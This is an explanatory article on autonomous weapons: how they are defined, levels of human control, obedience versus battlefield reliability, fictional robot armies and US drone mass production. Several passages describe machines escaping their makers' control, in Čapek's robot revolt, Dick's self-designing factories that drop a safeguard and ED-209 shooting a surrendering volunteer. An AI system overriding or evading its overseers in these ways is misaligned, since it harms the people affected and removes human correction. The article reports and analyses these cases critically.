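# Mass-produced autonomous combat robots: scale, human oversight and battlefield reliability

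## What makes a combat robot autonomous, obedient or reliable

A combat robot is an armed machine with no crew aboard. Armies use combat robots on land and at sea, but by far the largest number are in the air, where most are small drones that pilots control by radio. For about a century, engineers, officers and novelists have imagined fighting machines built by the thousand in factories and needing little supervision on the battlefield. Some proposals aim instead to improve human fighters with drugs, implants or powered armour.

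Buyers often first see these robots at a demonstration, where one crosses a range, finds the target its operator named and hits it. The audience concludes that it will do the same in a war. They may be right or badly wrong, and to tell which, we need to define our terms carefully, starting with "autonomous".

### Who picks the target

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, not how it looks. A walking robot with a rifle is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier aims and fires it by radio. An autonomous weapon also does not need to contain artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

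In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A buried mine fits this definition. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, shape, movement, weight or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of one type of vehicle. The person who switched it on therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

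The American definition is almost the same. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as *DoDD 3000.09*, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may search for and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department classes it as autonomous because, after activation, it needs nobody's consent to strike. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes mines, which the ICRC includes.

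An imagined attack illustrates the differences. A lieutenant wants to stop enemy armoured vehicles from using a road behind a wood. She has a pilot and a one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it hits its target.

Under remote control, the pilot watches the video, flies the drone along the road, sees a vehicle, decides it is hostile and steers into it. If the enemy jams the control signal by transmitting radio noise, the attack probably fails.

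The pilot of a semi-autonomous drone finds the target vehicle and marks it on his screen. Software then tracks the vehicle and flies the final part of the attack, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests of it that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026. After a person chose a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, each drone had to lock on to it from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

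With an operator-supervised drone, the lieutenant names a two-kilometre stretch of road and a kind of target instead of a specific vehicle. When the software detects something that fits, the drone begins its dive while the pilot watches. The attack goes ahead unless he calls it off, which he has perhaps a few seconds to do.

If the drone also has no link, it is autonomous without supervision. It flies to the road, its software finds a match, and it dives. The lieutenant learns what it struck only afterwards, if at all. Investigators believe a Russian drone worked roughly this way when it killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

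The drones in the last three versions could share an airframe, a camera and a computer. They differ in their software and in what the lieutenant's superiors allow her to do with it. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons even includes some "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers switch on only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. A careless crew could fire the same missile into a crowded area and hit something nobody had selected.

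The classification also depends heavily on the phrase "specific group of targets". An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. A weapon sent to attack "those eight tanks by the bridge" is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack "any tank of that model" is autonomous, even though the code that recognises the tanks may be identical.

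Not everyone uses "autonomous" in the Pentagon's sense, which explains some contradictions in the literature. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that is given a goal and works out the route, navigation, target and method of attack by itself. A few pages later, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars, arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition in the early 1990s. The Harpy had only one kind of target, which was easy to find because radars transmit signals. Calling a weapon "autonomous" therefore conveys little unless one also knows what it can recognise and where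 the army allows it to operate.

### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon, people mostly describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can stop an attack the machine has begun, and out of the loop if neither is true. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

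The match is only rough. An operator who selects a formation of eight tanks may be approving eight attacks at once, so a weapon can be semi-autonomous by the American definition without a person approving each strike. A supervised drone that loses its radio link has, in effect, no supervisor, and its design determines whether it then breaks off or continues the mission. If it continues, the human is out of the loop from that point, even though the weapon's classification hasn't changed.

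Sales material can also confuse readers about how autonomous a weapon is. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the aircraft can reportedly complete a whole mission unaided. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. An observer who sees a weapon demonstrated in one mode, with or without human approval of targets, learns little about how it behaves in the other.

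Outlook India notes that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal classifications, and that how much control a human really has depends on the weapon's design, its deployment and whether an operator can intervene in time. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to work out an international instrument on these weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

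### Doing what the order says and doing what it meant

Autonomy depends on whether a person or the machine chooses what to do. Whether the machine then does the right thing is a separate question, which involves both obedience and reliability. These two tend to be hard to tell apart in a demonstration.

Obedience means that the machine carries out its orders, and does not imply loyalty or willingness. A trial can show demonstrated obedience, which means that the machine followed its operators' orders under conditions the organisers chose. Battlefield reliability is the probability that the machine does what the commander intended under combat conditions, including enemy interference.

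The Department of Defense requires something close to reliability in this sense. Its weapons must work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and they must complete their attacks in line with what commanders and operators intended. The department's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, human mistakes and unforeseen situations, as well as broken parts and coding errors. A drone that attacks a plywood decoy tank has failed by this standard, even if every component worked. The department adds that a weapon that avoids mistakes by never attacking does not meet the standard.

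A hypothetical example shows how far a drone's reliability in combat can fall below its performance in a demonstration. Suppose the drone hits the intended vehicle in 95% of flights over a quiet range and in 30% of flights under heavy jamming. If half of its combat flights meet jamming, its reliability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 63%. If the enemy buys more jammers and 90% of flights meet jamming, reliability falls to about 37%, even though the drone is the same. A demonstration on the quiet range measures only the 95% figure. It doesn't measure the hit rate under jamming or how often the drone will meet jamming, and the enemy has a good deal of influence over both.

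A machine can be obedient without being reliable. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then hunt down single tanks in the area, they are still following the instruction in a sense, but the formation the commander selected no longer exists. If a friendly tank has since driven into the area, the same instruction may produce what the department calls an unintended engagement, an attack on something that commanders never meant to hit.

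People also misidentify targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was at one spot. He authorised his men to fire and they obeyed, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because software computes probabilities and does not judge. His story is weak support for this, since an experienced officer with every advantage made the error, and he allows that software which flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. The episode shows only that obedient subordinates will carry out a commander's mistaken order.

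A robot can also be reliable without being obedient. Suppose the lieutenant's pilot orders the drone to follow the river, but its software detects jamming along the water, takes it over a ridge instead and hits the right vehicle. The drone has disobeyed the order about its route but done what the lieutenant wanted. A mine is a simpler example. Once a soldier has armed it, it responds to no further orders, yet it may do exactly what its owner wanted, which was to keep vehicles off a road. After a ceasefire, the owner no longer wants this, but the mine still threatens any vehicle that uses the road.

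The river example also shows why armies cannot simply ask for machines that follow the spirit of an order. Software that can leave the river for a good reason can also leave it for a bad one, and one successful flight is not enough to tell which kind of rule produced the detour.

### Enhanced, attritable, swarming

An enhanced agent is a machine or augmented human meant to outperform an ordinary soldier in combat. Examples would include a humanoid robot that never tires and an infantryman with an implant that sharpens his reactions. It makes sense to treat the two together because, for both, following an order is different from achieving its purpose.

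An attritable robot is one cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose it. The price that qualifies depends on the buyer. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a target-lock module from $150 and says it adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone, which implies a drone costing roughly $750 to $1,500. The US Air Force, according to Hindustan Times, is aiming for about $30 million apiece for the uncrewed jets that will fly beside its fighters, around a third of the price of an F-35. The term covers only the loss of the machine, and commanders are still accountable for the harm it does, such as hitting a bus.

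A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another instead of each being steered by a person, so fifty drones with fifty pilots are not a swarm. In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, and a military researcher said that the drones could plan their own flight paths when jammed. Nobody has independently verified the claim.

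### From radio tanks to drones

Remote control came before autonomy. In the 1930s the Red Army converted light tanks to radio control, with a crew steering from a second tank behind, and it sent some of them against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Germany put more effort into demolition vehicles. The best known, the Goliath, was a low, tracked box of explosives that a soldier drove towards a bunker or tank through a cable that unrolled behind it. Cutting the cable stopped the machine. Despite this weakness, Russian units now fly large numbers of drones on fibre-optic cable, because an enemy cannot jam it.

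Militaries first let machines pick targets in defensive weapons, where people had little time to act. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. Other air-defence guns and missiles gained similar modes. Their job was easier than that of a robot on a street because their targets were fast objects in open sky or over water. The ICRC reports that militaries still use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The armed ground robots of the 2000s, by contrast, were remotely controlled. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots, small tracked vehicles with a machine gun on top, to Iraq, where a soldier aimed and fired each one from a control box.

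In the war in Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that they cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical attack by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Besides the pilot, the crew may include someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides on the strike. Most drones also depend on a continuous radio link, and jamming along the front defeats many of them before they arrive. That pressure, more than any wish for independent robots, has pushed both armies towards last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance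 had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to use it.

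## Robot and enhanced-soldier armies in fiction

Robot armies appeared in plays before the Red Army had radio-controlled tanks. The better stories contain careful thinking about factories, orders and safeguards, and both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons borrow from them, though fiction can't be used to predict how a real drone will behave. The works can be compared on three points: what makes the fighters cheap and numerous, what is supposed to keep them obedient, and what fails. The failure is often surprising, because in several of the best-known works the fighters never disobey anyone.

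### Čapek's $150 robot

The word "robot" came into English through Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play that Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair put into English in 1923. In the play, an island factory makes robots of flesh rather than metal, mixing enough artificial living paste for a thousand at a time. Young Rossum, the engineer who designed them, thought the best worker was the cheapest, so he left out every human trait that wasn't needed for weaving or counting. Over fifteen years, the price of a robot fell from $10,000 to $150, including clothes. He also tried an enhanced model twelve feet tall, but its limbs kept snapping off, and the company went back to the ordinary size.

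The managers expect obedience because they believe a robot has no wishes that could conflict with an order. They demonstrate this to a visitor, Helena Glory. Harry Domin, the general manager, orders one robot to take his typist, who is also a robot, to the dissecting room so that the staff can cut her open. The first robot moves to do it, and the typist doesn't object. This is a severe and genuine test, and robots of that make do obey, but it can't show whether robots the factory builds later will obey too.

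The managers have one awkward piece of evidence, which is that a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. They call this "Robot's Cramp", treat it as a mechanical fault and send the robot to the stamping mill. This keeps the rest of the stock looking sound but destroys every specimen that might have explained the fault.

Ten years later, governments have turned the robots into soldiers. Helena reads in a newspaper that robot troops in an occupied territory have killed more than 700,000 citizens, "evidently at the order of their commander". In Madrid, robot infantry has fired on a crowd, killing or wounding 9,000 people. People have stopped having children, and universities are petitioning for fewer robots to be made. The company's shareholders refuse, and the governments want more robots for their armies.

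Then the robots revolt, and the managers argue about why. Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he secretly changed the robots' "irritability" because Helena hoped that more human robots would hate people less. He altered only a few hundred. Busman, the business manager, calculates that this is about one robot in a million and dismisses the explanation. He blames "the number" of robots, which outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and says the factory made that many because of demand, not because management chose to.

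The two explanations are more compatible than Busman thinks. The leaders come from the altered robots, and the unaltered millions obey the order in the leaders' handbill to kill all human beings and then go back to work. If so, most of the rebelling robots are following orders as usual, but from new commanders.

Domin's answer to the revolt is to build more factories. Each country would make "National Robots" of its own colour and language, and Domin would stir up hatred between them for ages to come so that they could never combine. Making the robots different also has some engineering sense, because variety limits how far a fault can spread. Identical machines are vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many copies at once.

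### Factories without people

Čapek's factory has managers who could, in principle, close it, but no human dares to approach the automatic factories in Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953). The factories are deep underground behind Soviet lines, and because they run without human action, they make large numbers of "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades. The claws fight for the United Nations side in a war that has already burned most of Europe and North America.

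Claws attack anything warm and alive. UN soldiers wear a wrist tab that emits radiation and disables nearby claws. The claws cannot distinguish UN soldiers from Russians, so they also kill any UN soldier who loses his tab. In the ICRC's vocabulary, their target profile is a living body.

The story opens with two UN soldiers watching a lone Russian approach. They hold their fire because they expect the claws to deal with him. The claws kill him, and he turns out to be carrying a note asking for talks. The Russians want to talk because the factories have begun to design new types of claw by themselves. Some look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers take them in, and the robots then kill everyone in the bunker. The new types have a lead lining, so the tabs no longer stop them.

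One of the surviving soldiers tells Major Hendricks, the American officer who has come to negotiate, that the claws are "doing what they were designed to do," and none of them has rebelled. The factories' job was to make claws that were better at reaching people, and the tabs were one of the obstacles. The designers had put the safeguard into the early models but left it out of the factories' instructions. Hendricks wonders whether the robots are a new species that will succeed mankind, while Rudi, a Polish soldier, insists they are machines with a job, and the plot doesn't depend on which of them is right.

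In an essay on the weapon systems of the twenty-first century, published in the 1980s, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagines armies replacing soldiers with mass-produced swarms of artificial insects. The essay takes the form of a report on a history book from the future. Each generation of weapons costs more than the last, so armies can afford fewer of them, and nuclear missiles make anything large a target. The generals therefore switch to tiny weapons. The insects run on something like instinct, which Lem thinks is enough for most soldiering.

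Keeping Lem's insect army loyal is no problem, because an insect can't form a plan of its own. But the difference between war and peace breaks down. Even if every insect carries out its orders perfectly, no government knows whether it is at war, because an attack can pass for an epidemic or a run of bad weather. The victims can't be sure who attacked them, or whether anyone did.

### ED-209 in the boardroom

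In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), a conglomerate called Omni Consumer Products (OCP) runs the Detroit police. The favourite project of its second-in-command, Dick Jones, is the Enforcement Droid Series 209, or ED-209. According to Booker Horror's *ROBOCOP (Director Paul Verhoeven, 1987)*, OCP plans to use it first as a police robot and then sell it to the military for combat. ED-209, which a Voice Media Group review calls "a walking antiaircraft emplacement", has two legs and guns instead of hands.

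Jones demonstrates ED-209 to the board. A young executive named Kinney volunteers to play the criminal, and Jones's people give him a pistol to point at the robot. ED-209 tells him he has twenty seconds to drop it. Kinney throws the gun on the floor, but the robot keeps counting, announces that the penal code now entitles it to use physical force, and shoots him dead. According to Filmsite, he falls onto the model of the city that OCP plans to build.

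Jones has chosen the room, the volunteer and the script for the trial, and there is no smoke, crowd or enemy. ED-209 fails to obey even under these favourable conditions. The technicians in the room cannot stop it in time, so human supervision fails too.

Viewers disagree about what went wrong. According to MovieMaker, ED-209 doesn't see the gun drop. *Fridge / RoboCop (1987)*, a page on the fan wiki TV Tropes and so a weak source, suggests that the robot had an order to make Kinney put the gun down and did not count throwing it away as compliance. Or the software may have registered the surrender but had no instruction to cancel the countdown. These faults would need different repairs, in the sensors, the wording of the rule or the program's logic, but people watching in the boardroom could not tell them apart.

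Jones tells the chairman he is sure it is "only a glitch". He has no way of knowing this, and a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the directors had thought ED-209 equally likely to be a sound machine, which would misjudge one surrender in 100, or a bad one, which would misjudge one in two. A successful demonstration would have moved the odds to only about two to one in favour of the sound machine, because a bad one also passes half the time. The killing moves them to 50 to one in favour of the bad machine. A single failure under easy conditions is much stronger evidence than a single success, though the board cannot judge from it how hard the fault will be to fix.

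In *RoboCop*, according to Filmsite, the chairman objects that the setback could cost $50 million in interest payments on the new city, but he does not order an investigation. Bob Morton, an ambitious younger executive, offers a rival product, a cyborg policeman, and the chairman approves it.

ED-209 survives all this. Later in the film, Jones confronts Morton and complains that he has lost a guaranteed military sale, a renovation programme and twenty-five years of spare parts, and he asks who cares whether the machine worked. His reasoning is horrible but consistent. The seller can earn money for decades from the contract, the refits and the parts, and a machine that keeps breaking needs more parts. The same fan wiki points out that his plan is a much sounder business than Morton's. Each RoboCop requires a particular dead policeman and a great deal of money, so RoboCops can't be mass-produced.

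By the end of the film an ED-209 is guarding the company's headquarters. According to the same Voice Media Group review, the robots in the 2014 remake are already in military service when the story begins, and OCP is lobbying to use them on American streets. Neumeier has said he meant the original machine to represent the American policy of "urban pacification" in Vietnam being brought home to the United States.

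RoboCop's satire of arms buying leaves out the buyer. Jones describes the sale as guaranteed, and no military officer is shown asking for test results. A defense ministry that followed the Pentagon's current reliability rules could not accept ED-209, so Jones's plan needs a customer who ignores such rules or signs before testing is finished. The film is persuasive about why a seller would want such a customer, but it offers no evidence of how often buyers accept such a deal.

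### When obedience works

The *Star Wars* films contain two mass-produced armies. In *The Phantom Menace* (1999), the Trade Federation, a league of merchants, invades a planet with battle droids controlled from a single ship in orbit. The droids are loyal, but when a boy blows up the ship, all those on the battlefield stop where they stand. Central control presumably keeps each droid simple, but it also lets the enemy disable the whole army by destroying one target.

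*Attack of the Clones* (2002) introduces an army of clones. A laboratory on a remote planet grows them from one bounty hunter, speeds up their childhood and alters their genes so that they will obey any order without question. When the Jedi knight Obi-Wan Kenobi visits, 200,000 are ready and a million more are on the way. His hosts boast that the clones are far better than droids because they can think creatively, and they show him ranks of clones at drill. The drill fairly represents the clones' ability, and they go on to fight well for three years under Jedi generals.

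In *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), the head of the government, who has secretly been running both sides of the war, sends the clones a prepared command known as Order 66. The clones are functioning correctly when they turn and shoot their generals. The later television series *The Clone Wars* adds a hidden implant that compels them to obey, perhaps because viewers had grown fond of the clones and wanted an excuse for them. In either version, Kenobi could not have learned whose orders came first by watching the clones drill.

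RoboCop has the same defect on a smaller scale. He is a murdered policeman whom OCP has rebuilt as a cyborg, and he follows three published directives about serving the public and upholding the law. Jones has secretly added a fourth, which prevents RoboCop from acting against a senior officer of the company. It doesn't affect his patrols, but it shuts him down when he tries to arrest Jones, and he can act only after the chairman fires Jones.

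*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, made with Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and showed at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It begins with a salesman on stage releasing a palm-sized drone, which finds a dummy and destroys its head while the audience applauds. The drones are cheap and small enough to use in large numbers, and they pick their victims by face recognition. They work just as the salesman says, and unknown buyers later use swarms of them to kill politicians and students.

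Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, objected to the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He thought its plot depended on doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would develop a defence, and that terrorists could both obtain the drones and launch them in a coordinated attack. Russell and three colleagues published a reply defending the film's warning and disagreeing with Scharre about production, defences and smuggling. Neither side expected the drones to turn on their owners.

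### Whether the stories change minds

Supporters of autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners of frightening people with Hollywood monsters. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this claim in an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They also summarised it for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers.

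Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

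Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans. When people gave reasons in their own words, they wrote about moral and tactical worries, and few mentioned science fiction.

That is decent evidence against the charge that campaigners have manufactured public fear with a scary name, but weaker evidence that fiction has no influence. With about 500 people in each half and a yes-or-no answer, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions but not the viewing, so any link between viewing and attitudes may exist because people who already distrust armed machines enjoy films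 about them. Everyone in both halves had also grown up in a country where *The Terminator* is a common reference, and a reminder in a questionnaire can't measure the effect of thirty years of that exposure.

Carpenter had found in earlier survey work that calling the campaign against the weapons the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for it. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are frightening, whatever they are called, though she thought the name did affect press coverage. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that context still matters a good deal. In his experiments, public support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. The two findings are compatible, because a claim of military need can change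 people's views even if a frightening name has little effect. Dick's soldiers make such a claim when the claws make them uneasy, telling each other that the Russians would have invented the claws if their own side hadn't.

A film can also make robots more familiar. In an experiment by Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterwards than people who watched a different film. The study covered humanoid robots in general, not weapons, so it shows only that fiction can teach people what a new machine is.

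### Novelists at the defence ministry

Some governments pay for fiction about war. In 2020 the French defence ministry's innovation agency set up the Red Team with the university Paris Sciences et Lettres. The agency asked this group of about ten science-fiction writers and illustrators to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. In one story a pirate nation forms at sea, and in another people live in closed communities that each see their own filtered version of reality. The ministry published some scenarios and kept others secret.

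In 2016, the US Marine Corps published a set of science-fiction stories about future wars, after a workshop where professional writers coached serving marines. Britain's defence laboratory commissioned its own collection from the American authors P. W. Singer and August Cole and released it in 2023.

The case for these projects is that planners tend to prepare for a somewhat improved version of the last war, while a novelist has no military career to risk by suggesting something embarrassing. But a scenario shows only that somebody can imagine an attack, not how likely it is, and a good story can make the attack seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union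 would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to picture. Officers who read a scenario about pirates are likely to overestimate its probability in the same way.

### The trouble with revolt

Čapek saw in 1920 that when a machine's price falls from thousands of dollars to hundreds, different people buy it for different purposes, and nobody feels responsible for the total. Dick and Verhoeven also saw that machines can carry out orders in ways their makers didn't intend. Dick's claws follow their instruction even in cases their makers meant to exempt, and Verhoeven's ED-209 may have killed a man because of how it interpreted "put down". Wanting the sale is enough to explain the harm done by Čapek's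 shareholders and Verhoeven's executive Dick Jones.

Most of these machines are unrealistically reliable, though. Dick's claws repair themselves in radioactive ash. Jamming never throws the drones in *Slaughterbots* off course, and they never hit the wrong person. ED-209 is more believable than most because it later tries to follow RoboCop down a staircase, falls over and can't get up.

Fiction differs most from the weapons armies now have when it shows robots choosing to revolt. The robots in Čapek's R.U.R. need a grievance, a leader and a way to send one another orders, and their revolt becomes possible only after Dr Gall's secret experiment. A drone that dives at a heat signature has nothing like a grievance, so an army that worried mainly about resentment would be checking for the wrong fault.

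Admirers of these stories can reasonably reply that revolt dramatizes loss of control for an audience that needs to see somebody refuse an order. The problem remains without the hatred, as in *Second Variety*, where the safeguard fails even though nothing rebels. Other examples are a mine that still works after a ceasefire and a supervised drone that loses its radio link and continues its attack.

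The reply works in many cases, but not for the massacres that come before the revolt in Čapek's play. The officer whose robots killed 700,000 people in the occupied territory was still in control of them, as were the clones' master and whoever bought the drones in *Slaughterbots*. The robots, clones and drones did exactly what they were told, so giving their owners a better off switch would have saved nobody.

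## From prototypes to mass production

Armies have found it hard to get from one good machine to thousands. Engineers often build a prototype by hand with the best parts they can find, and it shows only that the design can work. To mass-produce it, a manufacturer has to finalize the design, find parts for thousands of copies and build them at a steady rate. The army then has to inspect the deliveries, train crews, stock spares and update the software as the enemy adapts.

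The slowest of these steps limits how many drones reach the battlefield. Suppose a factory can assemble 5,000 drones a month but can buy only 3,000 sets of motors, inspectors can clear 2,500 drones, and the army has enough trained crews to fly 1,000. The army will use about 1,000 drones a month, and a second factory wouldn't increase that number. Another 1,500 will go into storage and slowly become obsolete. A defence minister could still accurately announce a capacity of 5,000 a month, even though the army can use only a fifth of that.

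### Where production gets stuck

Manufacturers want a design that stays the same for years, but a drone that works this spring may be useless by autumn. The Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's main attempt to buy small drones in bulk, deals with this by holding a new competition, called a Gauntlet, about every six months and ordering one-way attack drones from the firms that score best. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that only 24% of the drones in the first round, in February and March 2026, flew 10 kilometres. In the second round, in August, all 11 models that officials tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres. Some of that gain comes from selection, because a qualifying event in June had already narrowed a field of 49 companies. But the designs also changed, and the army was still receiving first-round drones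 when the second round began.

A firm that delivers its orders can still lose the next round. UDD, the American arm of a large Ukrainian manufacturer, was one of only three companies to deliver their whole first-round order by mid-August. TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* reports that UDD was not among the second-round winners. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category. It had taken over another firm's first-round order, and the Pentagon's public tracker showed no deliveries against that order.

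In the first round, the Pentagon wanted half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on that tracker, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts that the US military can legally buy. American law rules out many Chinese components, and few other factories make enough sensors, motors, batteries, chips and navigation systems.

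Officials had expected the shortage and partly wanted it, since unmet demand gives American suppliers a reason to expand. In February, the programme's leaders warned senators that the first order might strain component makers. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, also said that from the second round they expected to refuse drones with motors or batteries from "covered countries", a legal category that includes China. The rule makes every drone slower and more expensive to build, but it is hard to argue with, because relying on Chinese motors would be a weakness in a war with China.

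Shortages also make trial results a less reliable guide to the machines produced later. A firm that can't get the motor it used in the competition may fit a different one. The new drone has the same name and shape as the one soldiers tested, but it may fly a shorter distance or shake its camera more, which gives the tracking software a worse picture.

Acceptance checks are meant to catch such changes. In August, the tracker marked every drone delivered by UDD, the British-Ukrainian partnership Skycutter and the Californian firm ModalAI as "pending inspection". Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faulty components or were behind with the paperwork. Inspectors can miss faults when they check only a sample. If one drone in 20 is faulty and they test 20 from a large batch, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that every drone they test will work.

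For the second round, the Pentagon made production part of the contest. Each company had about five weeks to deliver 120 armed drones, and judges considered how its manufacturing and supply chain performed, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. A firm can't easily build 120 drones by hand in five weeks, so this tests production capacity much better than flying a single prototype does. But the largest order that followed was for 14,000 drones, more than a hundred times as many.

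Training drone crews takes longer than building drones. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks (2026), who heads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare office, told senators that Russia's Rubicon drone unit buys its own equipment centrally, develops new tactics and trains its own operators. He credited Russia's advantage to this organisation as much as to the technology. The US Army had an experimental drone battalion but returned it to ordinary infantry work in 2026, and lawmakers from both parties asked why. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push* reports that the army's chief technology officer replied that the battalion had always been temporary. Even if it was, soldiers who learn a skill in a temporary unit tend to lose it when they return to their old jobs. The Pentagon is now creating permanent career tracks for drone operators.

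One-way attack drones need fewer spares than tanks because they are destroyed when they hit their targets. They still need some, since crews crash many drones in training and batteries lose capacity in storage. Ground robots and jets that return from missions need a stock of parts for as long as they are in service.

Software is the easiest part of a drone to change after production. The Pentagon has chosen the American company Shield AI to put its Hivemind piloting software on LUCAS, a cheap long-range attack drone, and the Pentagon wants software that can run on any inexpensive airframe. An engineer who finds a way around a new kind of jamming could then send the fix to the whole fleet in a day. A bad update would spread just as fast and give every drone the same fault, a common-mode failure. Each update also makes the drone slightly different from the one the army tested.

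### Replicator and its successors

The Biden administration started the Replicator initiative in 2023 in response to China's military build-up. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems by August 2025. The Pentagon has kept the number fielded secret, but The Washington Times (2025) found that it seemed to be only in the hundreds.

Officials who had worked on the programme blamed turf wars inside the Pentagon and resentment among established arms companies, some of which thought the office in charge favoured Silicon Valley. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion piece, says that many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and that some of the drones Replicator chose had technical faults. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials repeatedly had to move money from elsewhere,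 and Congress grew tired of this. One former official concluded that traditional contractors often can't raise production quickly, while firms with venture capital can. The shortages in Drone Dominance suggest he was too optimistic about the venture-backed firms, since they also depend on suppliers for their motors.

In late 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator's whole portfolio to a new office under Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group had $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the White House requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Defense One explains that the request would give the group up to five years to commit most of the money, because an office of its size doesn't have enough lawyers and contracting officers to spend so much in a year.

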